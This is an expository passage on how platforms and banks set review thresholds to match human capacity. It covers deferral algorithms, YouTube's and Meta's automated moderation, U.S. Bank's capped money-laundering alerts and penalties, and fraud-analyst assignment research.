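Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but loses nothing while admitted posts wait. The benchmark still has some loss because reviewers can't see every post. BACID's average additional loss grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime, so the limit doubles if posts circulate for four times as long. No deterministic rule with fixed settings can improve on square-root growth in every case.

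Two simpler policies, referring every post and referring none, do much worse. Suppose one post arrives every hour and a review takes two hours on average. The benchmark has people review half the posts, so it loses half of what the platform would lose with no review. If the platform refers every post, the backlog grows until most new posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone opens them. Over a long enough period, this policy loses at least two-thirds of the no-review amount. Under both policies, the additional loss can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime.

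The researchers also simulated a platform whose capacity dropped from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. BACID stayed close to the benchmark and beat five other policies. One of the five was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period but did not use the actual length of the queue, so a good staffing forecast may not be enough in sudden surges.

### Posts that nobody labels

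So far the software has been given the harmfulness of each type of post. A real platform has to estimate this from the labels of its reviewers, who label only the posts they receive, much as fraud models are trained only on the cases that investigators open.

A common remedy is to assume the highest plausible loss for types of content with few labels, so that more of them get into the queue. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their simulation, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, and text posts circulate ten times as long as videos. The texts arrive first and always have the longer queue, so reviewers work only on texts. They review none of the about 38,000 videos that arrive, and without any labels for videos, the software leaves them all up.

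Their solution is a separate queue with room for one post. A post can enter if the software can't yet tell whether posts of its type do more harm than good. Reviewers check the post in this queue before any others. Once there are enough labels to settle the question, posts of that type no longer qualify. In the simulation, the software soon learned that the videos were harmful. Another version learns from features that several types share, so a label on one type also helps classify similar types.

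This works like an audit of the types about which the software is most uncertain. It might still have missed the Christchurch video. If the software mistook an attack for an ordinary game stream, it would put the video in a type that already has plenty of labels, so there would be no reason to request another. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows how long each post will circulate, and that the harmfulness of each type never changes, which does not hold when people are trying to evade detection.

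### Language models with busy experts

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem for a language model that can answer questions or refer them to experts. The system might measure confidence by how many of several attempts produce the same answer. The best policy applies Chow's rule to the model's accuracy at each confidence level, but counts the delay to later questions as part of the cost of a referral. If a wrong answer costs 10 and a growing backlog raises the cost of a referral from 2 to 5, the system goes from referring questions when the model's accuracy is below 80% to referring them only when it is below 50%.

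The system has to learn these accuracies from the questions it refers, so a few lucky answers early on can permanently skew its estimates. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence. There is a 17% chance that the first five answers the experts check are all correct. A system that relied on those five alone would estimate 100% accuracy and stop referring such questions, so it would get no further expert checks to correct the estimate.

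The researchers' algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence. For an expected total of 50,000 questions, its formula gives an accuracy of only 7% after five correct answers in a row, and the estimate passes 80% after 60. In a test on medical questions with a small Qwen model, an algorithm that ignored the queue did just as well while the experts kept up, but much worse when they fell behind. The experts in this study, like Lykouris and Weng's reviewers, are always right.

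### YouTube with fewer reviewers in 2020

The pandemic was a rough test of what happens when a platform suddenly loses reviewers. Normally, YouTube's software flags videos and people check them. Reviewers clear millions of the flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In spring 2020, when many reviewers had to stay at home, YouTube let the software remove more videos without review instead of limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check. It knew that some of the removed videos would be harmless.

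The table combines removals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* with appeals from Tubefilter (2020).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

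Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, but reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The second quarter had 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements than the first. If as many appeals as in the first quarter succeeded at that quarter's rate, about three-quarters of the additional ones succeeded. That suggests the additional removals were much less accurate than the usual ones, at least among videos whose owners appealed.

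There could have been far more than 161,000 wrongful removals, because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The total was probably well below half of all removals, though, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that about 3.2 million of the removed videos were spam. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos it removed without human review. This was fairer to owners but gave them one less reason to appeal, so the appeal figures may miss some wrongful removals.

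Automation did act quickly. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also deliberately accepted more errors on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. In those areas, it may be reasonable to accept some unnecessary removals to catch dangerous videos sooner.

YouTube had in effect moved much of its human review from before removal to after it. This takes less work, because people have to check only the removals that somebody disputes. But it corrects only wrongful removals, since nobody appeals when software leaves a harmful video up. The figures reflect both the loss of reviewers and the decision to remove more, so they can't show how accurate the software would have been at its old settings. YouGov notes that YouTube brought back human moderators later that year.

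### Meta's case for automation

Meta chose to shift toward AI moderation, announcing in March that it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and the company aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

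Meta argues, in part, that the new models are better than people, making 13% fewer mistakes on average and finding 10% more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the AI found more than twice as many adult sexual solicitation violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 daily attempts at login theft that no review team had caught. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

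Automation can also spare people from disturbing material. RTÉ quotes Meta as saying the systems can take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content". This is a strong argument where software can recognise such content reliably, because fewer people should then have to see it. But Meta also wants its remaining reviewers to concentrate on severe and difficult posts, so each may see a larger share of the worst material.

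Saving money is another likely motive, though Meta denies it. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the savings run to billions of dollars and will help pay for Meta's AI investments.

Meta does not give the error rates behind its 13% figure, and an average shows little about whom the errors affect. If human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts and the AI makes 87, the AI could still do worse than people on political satire or in a less common language. Different reviewers also make different mistakes, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake on every similar post within minutes.

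heise online reports that the models learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new labels to correct the models with. Meta says people will continue to train the systems and check their performance, which should help if they also review posts that the software didn't flag.

### Errors in the autumn of 2026

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian some moderation teams had lost half their staff. They said the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrongful removals reversed. Meta rejects the criticism and says users can appeal.

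It is less clear whether a person decides those appeals. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users can often appeal only to more AI. YouTube's appeals in 2020 showed how often its software was wrong. But if a model similar to the one that made the original decision also decides the appeal, it may make the same mistake, and a low reinstatement rate would then be weak evidence of accuracy.

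The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier monthly rate. The group can count only the cases it hears about, so part of the rise may come from greater publicity.

In October, during Brazil's presidential election, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting its reach. Meta blamed technical errors, and Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat both candidates equally. Wallace reports that the company then listed 17 measures. Under one of them, a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This fixed rule can catch errors that the system makes confidently, but only for the few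 accounts it covers.

A two-hour review deadline can also be too long. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during its national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, so a reviewer could have met a two-hour deadline without shortening the suspension.

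## U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the number of investigators

A bank can leave many suspicious payments unreviewed without outsiders noticing, because nobody complains about them the way the owner of a post can when Meta or YouTube wrongly removes it. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest in the United States, did this for at least five years. In February 2018 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, fined it $185 million. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) quotes the bank's memos and test results.

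The bank's software referred cases based on written rules and profiles of what was normal for each customer, not because a model was unsure. But an organisation can end up setting a threshold to fit the size of its staff with any kind of score, and the bank's documents show in unusual detail how this happens.

### From payment to report

US banks must tell FinCEN about transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the payment has no lawful purpose. They normally have 30 days after detecting the activity to file a suspicious activity report. Investigators can use the report to open a case or to find more people involved in an existing one. The report records only a suspicion, so a bank that fails to file one has not necessarily missed a crime.

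Transaction monitoring software searches payments for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. An investigator reviews each alert and decides whether to file a report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes two tools U.S. Bank ran in a commercial package called SearchSpace. One, Security Blanket, scored events by how risky or unusual they looked, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised monthly alerts on the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 rules, called queries, that searched for particular signs of crime. A query might look for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash transactions.

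### How the bank limited its alerts

U.S. Bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, as the software's vendor had recommended. If the bank had instead investigated every account that reached a chosen score, the number of alerts would have risen when more accounts looked suspicious. With a fixed number, whether an account got an alert depended on how other customers behaved. Suppose the limit is 500, and exactly 500 accounts score 80 or more in March. If 900 accounts do so in April, the bank ignores 400 that it would have investigated a month earlier.

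As U.S. Bank grew, it also lowered the limit, from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It separately capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

Under another rule, once an account had produced an alert, no query could raise another on it for 90 days, even if the first had led to a report. This presumably saved investigators from examining the same activity twice. But a customer whose cash deposits raised an alert in January could start sending large sums abroad in February without any query raising a new one. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of just three queries found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the number at up to 6,000. Several of these alerts may have concerned the same account, so the number of missed reports was probably lower.

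Even when the software raised an alert, the bank did not always review it. In June 2013 the software raised alerts on the wire transfers of more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

### Too few investigators

The caps let the bank employ fewer people. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, FinCEN counted 30 and the U.S. Department of Justice counted 32. In notes that the Department dates to 2007 or earlier, an employee wrote that the number of query alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

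In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer expected 47% more alerts and more than twice as many inquiries from law enforcement. But the bank added investigators only when it acquired other banks, and it paid them so little that competitors hired them away.

Without a cap, 47% more alerts would probably have created a growing backlog. Capping alerts to match staffing avoids the backlog, so the queue looks healthy no matter how many cases the bank leaves out. Nobody investigated most of the excess cases at U.S. Bank, and *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a workload cap without specifying what should happen to such cases.

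### Testing just below the cut

From 2007, the bank used below-threshold testing, a limited audit of unflagged cases, to measure what its query caps missed.

1. Find the cases that fell immediately below the cut and so would not normally reach an investigator.
2. Take a sample of them.
3. Have investigators examine the sample as they would ordinary alerts.
4. Calculate the share that leads to a suspicious activity report.
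5. If the share is high, lower the threshold so that investigators see more of these cases.

In November 2011 the bank's staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of sampled transactions had led to a report. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%, which may be the spread between individual tests. At the 50% average, investigators could have filed one more report for every two additional cases they examined.

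By the referral rule described earlier, reviewing these cases was probably worthwhile. The law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful failure to report, or up to $100,000 if the transaction was that large. With a 50% chance of a missed report, each unread case exposed the bank to an expected penalty of up to $12,500 even under the lower limit. An investigator's time on one case presumably cost far less. However, a bank that did not expect anyone to discover the missing reports could still save money by not reviewing the cases.

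### What a sample below the cut can estimate

Suppose a query matches 1,000 accounts in a month, ranks them by score and raises alerts on the top 200. The bank examines a random 50 of the next 100 accounts, and 25 of those 50 lead to reports. It can then estimate that about 50 of the 100 call for a report. Since it has already examined half of the 100, the true number is probably between 40 and 60.

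The 50% rate comes from accounts near the cut, which have the highest scores of the 800 accounts without alerts. If the ranking works at all, the rate should be lower among accounts with lower scores, so applying 50% to all 800 would give too high an estimate, 400 missed reports. The bank needs samples from the lower ranks to find out how fast the rate falls. The table shows what it might find with 50 accounts from each band.

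| Rank | Accounts | Reports from a sample of 50 | Estimated missed reports | Reviews per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201–300 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 301–500 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 2 | 20 | 25 |

The estimated total is 110 missed reports, about a quarter of the first guess. The bank can use the last column to decide where to put the threshold. Investigating the first band would clearly be worthwhile, while the last band would take 500 reviews to produce about 20 reports. The estimate of 20 is very uncertain because the sample contained only two reports, and the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 65. The bank would need a larger sample from that band, for the same reason that audits of normal-tagged mammograms need thousands of scans.

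U.S. Bank's own figures also suggest that the rate of unexplained activity just below the alert limits was unusually high. In 2014 a consultant examined 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits. For 26 of them (38%), the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. The same was true of 21 of 97 accounts (22%) below Security Blanket's limit. The samples are small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 28% to 50% for the first group and 15% to 31% for the second.

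When the bank later reanalysed old transactions, 24,179 new alerts led to 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts. The 50% rate would have produced about 12,000 reports. The comparison is rough, because the reanalysis covered failures besides the caps and one report can deal with several alerts.

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports from April 2006 to December 2008 if it had kept Security Blanket's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. If the limit was 500 for that whole period, this is about one report for every 29 additional alerts, a much lower rate than in the sample of 97 accounts. But the sample counted accounts whose activity had no reasonable explanation, and investigators may not have filed a report on every one. A bank that compares such results over time therefore has to count the same outcome each time.

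### Transactions that the software never saw

U.S. Bank also had a gap in its monitoring of Western Union transfers. Until July 2014, non-customers could send money through Western Union at its branches, but the bank did not feed these transfers into SearchSpace. They therefore had no score, and sampling just below the alert threshold could not have revealed the gap. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers.

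Employees at the bank had noticed some suspicious transfers and filled in referral forms by hand. The anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the forms until June 2013. If someone had read them, the forms could have drawn attention to transfers the software missed, much as user reports can on a social network.

A random sample of all transactions would cover both gaps, but it would take far more work because suspicious activity is much rarer among them. Below-threshold testing takes little work because investigators look where missed cases are most common. This makes it a good way to decide whether to move a threshold but a poor way to estimate everything a bank misses.

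### The bank stops the tests

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds after seeing the test results. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. FinCEN concludes that the bank ended them because they showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem. In 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer had written that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews.

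The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned U.S. Bank several times against basing its monitoring on the size of its staff. The bank took steps to hide the caps from the OCC. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer deleted the references to the caps.

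An independent check of the software might also have exposed the caps. The OCC criticised the lack of one in 2008 and again in 2010. The manager responsible for SearchSpace then wrote the validation reports himself and had a colleague read and sign them. He told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars.

The bank began to correct its monitoring in June 2014, after questions from the OCC prompted its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

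### Late reports and penalties

The bank then searched six months of old transactions for each type of failure, or two six-month periods in some cases, to find activity it should have reported. FinCEN gives these results.

| Cause | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Caps and other limits on alerts | 1,528 | over $318 million |
| Unmonitored money transfers | 431 | over $12 million |
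| High-risk customers and cash services | 162 | over $380 million |
| Total | 2,121 | about $719 million |

The alert caps account for 72% of the late reports but only 44% of the money. The figure of 1,528 reflects more than the caps, because the bank had also widened what some queries searched for. But the caps lasted for years and the search covered only a small part of that time, so the total number of missed reports was probably much higher.

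The $185 million penalty covered all these failures and more than 5,000 inaccurate reports of cash transactions. According to FinCEN, the bank could settle it by paying $70 million to the Treasury and the rest through the Department of Justice's actions. The bank's parent company also admitted that the bank had wilfully failed to maintain an effective programme and to report suspicious transactions. Fines and forfeitures in the case exceeded $613 million, according to Bethencourt in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*. The staff and outside review that the bank had avoided would probably have cost less.

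In 2020 FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. It said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate. LaFontaine had the warnings in writing and did too little about them.

### What US supervisors now expect

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk management with a less prescriptive version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

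The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends three practices that apply directly to thresholds: comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened, continuing to monitor the model as customers and products change, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. Until 2012, U.S. Bank ran tests that compared outputs with outcomes. But the employees who wanted to act on the results could not get the thresholds changed, and the colleague who signed the validation reports was not expected to challenge anything.

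The guidance does not specify how many alerts a bank should investigate or how often it should test below the cutoff. It is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act if a bank breaks the law because it managed its models poorly. It also excludes purely rule-based software, so most of its advice probably would not apply to U.S. Bank's queries, though it might apply to Security Blanket's scores.

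The principles cover conventional machine-learning models but not generative AI or AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their own controls for these. If a bank used a language model to close alerts before an investigator saw them, the guidance would set no specific expectations for testing the closed alerts, though the law on reporting suspicious activity would still apply. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

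A separate proposal, which FinCEN (2026) published in April, would change how supervisors judge anti-money-laundering programmes. Under it, banks should direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, according to a summary by FinCEN (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the proposal also includes steps to support the use of AI and reduce banks' fear of enforcement. In June the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout these programmes, as Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposals in late October.

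Caps that a bank kept for five years and hid from its supervisor would probably still be a serious failure under the new rule. A less extreme cap might be harder to challenge. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* notes that auditors should not substitute their own judgement for a bank's risk-based design decisions, so an auditor who only thought a threshold was too high might have little influence. Below-threshold results would give the auditor a stronger case, because they measure whether the programme works, which is what auditors would test under the proposal.

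### Whether too many alerts also hide crime

Banks have a reasonable argument for investigating fewer alerts. Investigators who spend time on harmless activity have less time for serious cases, and a long run of false alarms may also make analysts less accurate. When FinCEN proposed an earlier version of the rule in 2024, commenters objected that it would not let banks move enough resources from low-risk to high-risk activity, and they feared that examiners might penalise banks that did. The Treasury now largely agrees, and FinCEN quotes the Treasury secretary's call to let banks "de-prioritize lower risks".

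In the worked example, the argument holds if the bank has time for only 300 reviews a month. It should then spend them on the top 300 accounts, because those ranked 501 to 1,000 would produce only one report for every 25 reviews. Better rules or a better model could also move accounts that call for a report up the ranking, so that the same staff find more of them.

But this is a weak defence of U.S. Bank. Half of the cases it sampled just below the cutoff led to reports, so they were not the harmless activity that banks want permission to ignore. A bank can show that its unread alerts are low-risk only by examining some of them, and U.S. Bank had stopped doing that.

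## Payment and benefit fraud: what analysts do with the cases they are sent

Card fraud usually has a victim who complains to the bank, which is rarely true of the money laundering that U.S. Bank's investigators looked for. An investigator can often settle a card fraud case with one phone call to the cardholder, so the hard part is choosing which cardholders to call.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one in commercial use. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit, and simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. The system approves the rest. More rules and a machine-learning model then compare each approved payment with the customer's habits and refer the most suspicious ones to investigators, who phone the cardholder. If the cardholder did not make the payment, the investigator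 blocks the card.

Review comes too late to stop the payment that raised the alert, but it can prevent the next one. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) studied a real system in which more than 90% of accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds and clears 99% of the honest payments. On 100,000 payments, it gives these results.

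| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are fraud. The model flags just 1% of honest payments, but there are 999 of them for every fraudulent one. For half of the alerts to be fraud, the model would have to clear 99.91% of honest payments while still catching 90% of the frauds.

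Even these alerts are too many for a small team to check. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used data from the payments company Worldline. The data had about 200,000 transactions a day, and investigators could check 100 cards a day. The model in the example would raise about 2,180 alerts a day on that many payments. If investigators picked 100 of them at random, they would find about eight frauds.

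Analysts find much more fraud when they start with the highest risk scores than when they start with the most uncertain cases. In Worldline's data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, but the share was 23% among cards that scored above 0.95 and 62% among those above 0.99. Among cards that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, where the model was least sure, 0.35% were fraudulent. Analysts who reviewed the 100 most uncertain cards each day would find about one fraud every three days.

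Carcillo and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, so a score of 0.5 means roughly that a payment looks as much like fraud as like an honest payment. Nearly all payments are honest, so the actual chance of fraud at that score is far below 50%. A bank that treated the scores as probabilities would badly overestimate its losses, though the scores still rank the cards well.

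The share of alerts that are real also depends on how much fraud there is that day. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators check 100, at most half of their checks can find fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore divide this share, the precision, by the highest precision possible that day. A team that finds 40 of the 50 has a precision of 40% but a normalised score of 80%. The bank can calculate this score only once it knows how many cards were fraudulent.

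Dal Pozzolo and colleagues make precise alerts the main goal of their model so that false alarms don't lead investigators to stop trusting it. This helps the investigators, but a bank that judges its model only by the alerts can't see the fraud it fails to flag.

### How analysts' verdicts train the model

Each phone call also produces a label, "fraudulent" or "genuine", that the bank can use to retrain the model. These labels arrive quickly, but they cover only the payments the model flagged and other recent payments on the same cards.

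For everything else, the bank waits for customers to complain. In the system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. The delay depends largely on when people look at their accounts. In *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, 75 people had found the fraud on a statement and 53 through a notification.

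If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the bank treats it as genuine. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed then enters the training data as a genuine payment. Retraining on it teaches the model to give similar frauds a low score.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its true label the "blind period". Fraudsters can change their methods during this time while keeping their payments similar to legitimate ones. A bank that watches only for unusual shifts in its payment data may not notice the change until complaints arrive.

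Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online card payments to test ways of learning from the two kinds of label. Their best approach was to train one model on investigators' verdicts and another on the older, delayed labels, then average the two scores. This produced more precise alerts than a single model trained on all the labels, because the many older labels no longer outweighed the few recent verdicts. The model trained only on verdicts did well at the top of the ranking, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments because it had seen few ordinary ones.

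The researchers also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check. This made the alerts less precise. Investigators check payments because they look fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraud. The same method worked when they replaced the investigators' verdicts with labels from randomly chosen payments above €500. It can correct for selection by amount, but not for selection that follows the fraud score so closely.

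### What random review can correct

A random audit of unflagged payments can find new kinds of fraud that the model has not learned to flag. If a new kind of fraud makes up one in 1,000 unflagged payments, a random check of 10,000 should find about ten cases, enough to show the bank that the problem exists and to provide the first examples for training the model.

But that would take the whole team 100 days at 100 checks a day. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that with random inspection, the share of fraud caught rises only in proportion to the share of payments inspected. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and that each such check leaves a riskier payment unreviewed.

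Carcillo and colleagues simulated a team that used five of its 100 daily checks on random payments. It did significantly worse than a team that always checked the 100 highest scores. At a fraud rate of about 0.2%, five random checks a day would find a fraud only about once every 100 days.

A method that needed no extra analyst reviews worked better. Each day the researchers took 1,000 random unreviewed payments, assumed they were genuine and added them to the training data. This raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.8%, because the model trained on more ordinary payments. About two of each 1,000 would be fraudulent, which hardly affects the overall ranking. But the method can't reveal a new fraud, since it labels every sampled payment as genuine.

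The simulation probably also undervalues random review. It lasted 60 days and took the simulated investigators' answers from Worldline's existing records. If those records listed an unnoticed fraud as genuine, a random check in the simulation could not find it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which studies insurance claims, makes the related point that a fair comparison of selection methods needs a sample of claims that investigators chose at random.

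That paper recommends a compromise in which the chance of an investigation is proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and its model gives one claim a 40% chance of fraud and the other nine 10% each. Under the usual rule, the insurer always investigates the first claim, but under the compromise it has a 4 in 13 chance of investigating that claim and a 1 in 13 chance of investigating each of the others. Since the insurer knows these chances, it can count each less suspicious claim it investigates as 13 claims when it estimates how common fraud is.

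This spreads investigations over moderately suspicious claims, but a claim with a predicted chance of fraud near zero will still almost never be picked. To find fraud among those claims, the insurer also needs to check a small sample chosen without using the score. A sensible sample size depends on how much undetected fraud might cost, and a few checks a day will take months or years to provide useful evidence.

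### FiFAR: 50 synthetic analysts

Once a bank has chosen which cases to refer, it has to decide which analyst gets each one. Analysts have different strengths, and a system that accounted for them could match cases to people. Developing one requires a large set of past decisions labelled by analyst, and banks have not published such data.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, therefore simulated 50 analysts at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They started from a public set of one million synthetic applications for bank accounts, which its makers had generated from real, anonymised ones. The researchers took the correct answer for each application and changed it with a probability that depended on the analyst and the application:

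chance of a false alarm = σ(b₀ − αs)

chance of a missed fraud = σ(b₁ + αs).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, b₀ and b₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, and s is a weighted sum of the application's details and the model's score. The weights differ between analysts, and α sets how strongly s affects their errors. If b₀ and b₁ are both −2 and α is 1, the false-alarm and missed-fraud rates are both 12% when s is 0. When s is 1, the false-alarm rate falls to 5% and the missed-fraud rate rises to 27%.

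Analysts in the "standard" group used the model's score and an average of twelve details. Three other groups relied heavily on the score, used fewer details, or were more likely to wrongly reject older customers. All four groups had similar overall error rates.

The system declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, referred the next highest to analysts until every analyst's daily list was full, and accepted the rest. In some tests, half of the analysts were absent. The table shows the weighted total of errors, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05. Without analysts, the model's total was 918.

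| Analysts available | Cases assigned at random | Cases assigned by predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Following the score heavily | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Using fewer details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older customers | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Referral lowered the cost in every test, but predicting each analyst's errors helped only when the analysts followed simple patterns. Random assignment worked better for the mixed and standard teams. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one.

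The analysts who relied heavily on the score reduced the cost by only 11%, compared with about 20% for the standard team, although the two teams had similar overall error rates. The analysts who relied on the score presumably made more of their mistakes on the same cases as the model. A bank that measured only its analysts' accuracy would think the two teams equally useful.

The biased analysts had the lowest cost but were also the least fair. With them, the age group with fewer false rejections had about 20% of the other group's rate, compared with about 30% with standard analysts. The cost measure counts a wrongly rejected customer the same at any age, so a bank that minimised it could end up preferring the biased team.

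### Giving each case to the best available analyst

A later method from Feedzai, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), did better. It trains one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank would normally have. Software then searches for the best way to assign the whole batch, given how many cases each analyst can take.

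Looking at the whole batch matters because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right on case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of being right on case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the system gives each case in turn to the best analyst still free, Ana gets the first and Ben the second, for an expected total of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them raises the total to 1.80, because Ana is only slightly better than Ben on the first case but much better on the second.

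The researchers tested the method with teams of nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. They report that it cut costs by an average of 8.4%, and the published costs suggest that the baseline was an earlier method that also models each analyst. Compared with random assignment, it cut costs by about 1% to 19%.

The 1% saving was too small to distinguish from chance. It came in a scenario where a missed fraud cost almost 90 times as much as a false alarm, and where the model of the analysts could not predict which of them was likely to be right. Overall, the results are more encouraging than FiFAR's, perhaps partly because the teams were smaller, so the model had about 2,900 past decisions for each analyst. A bank with high staff turnover might not have that many.

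Matching cases to analysts can also distort how a bank judges its staff. If the best analyst always gets the hardest cases, her accuracy will look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some random cases, so the bank can compare them fairly and see whether anyone's accuracy has changed. Like the random review of payments, this slightly lowers accuracy now but gives the bank better information later.

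### Analysts who tire or expect a different mix of cases

An analyst's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. If fraud analysts had the same error rates on the 999 false alerts in the earlier example, they would wrongly confirm about 173 as fraud early in the morning and 283 late in the morning.

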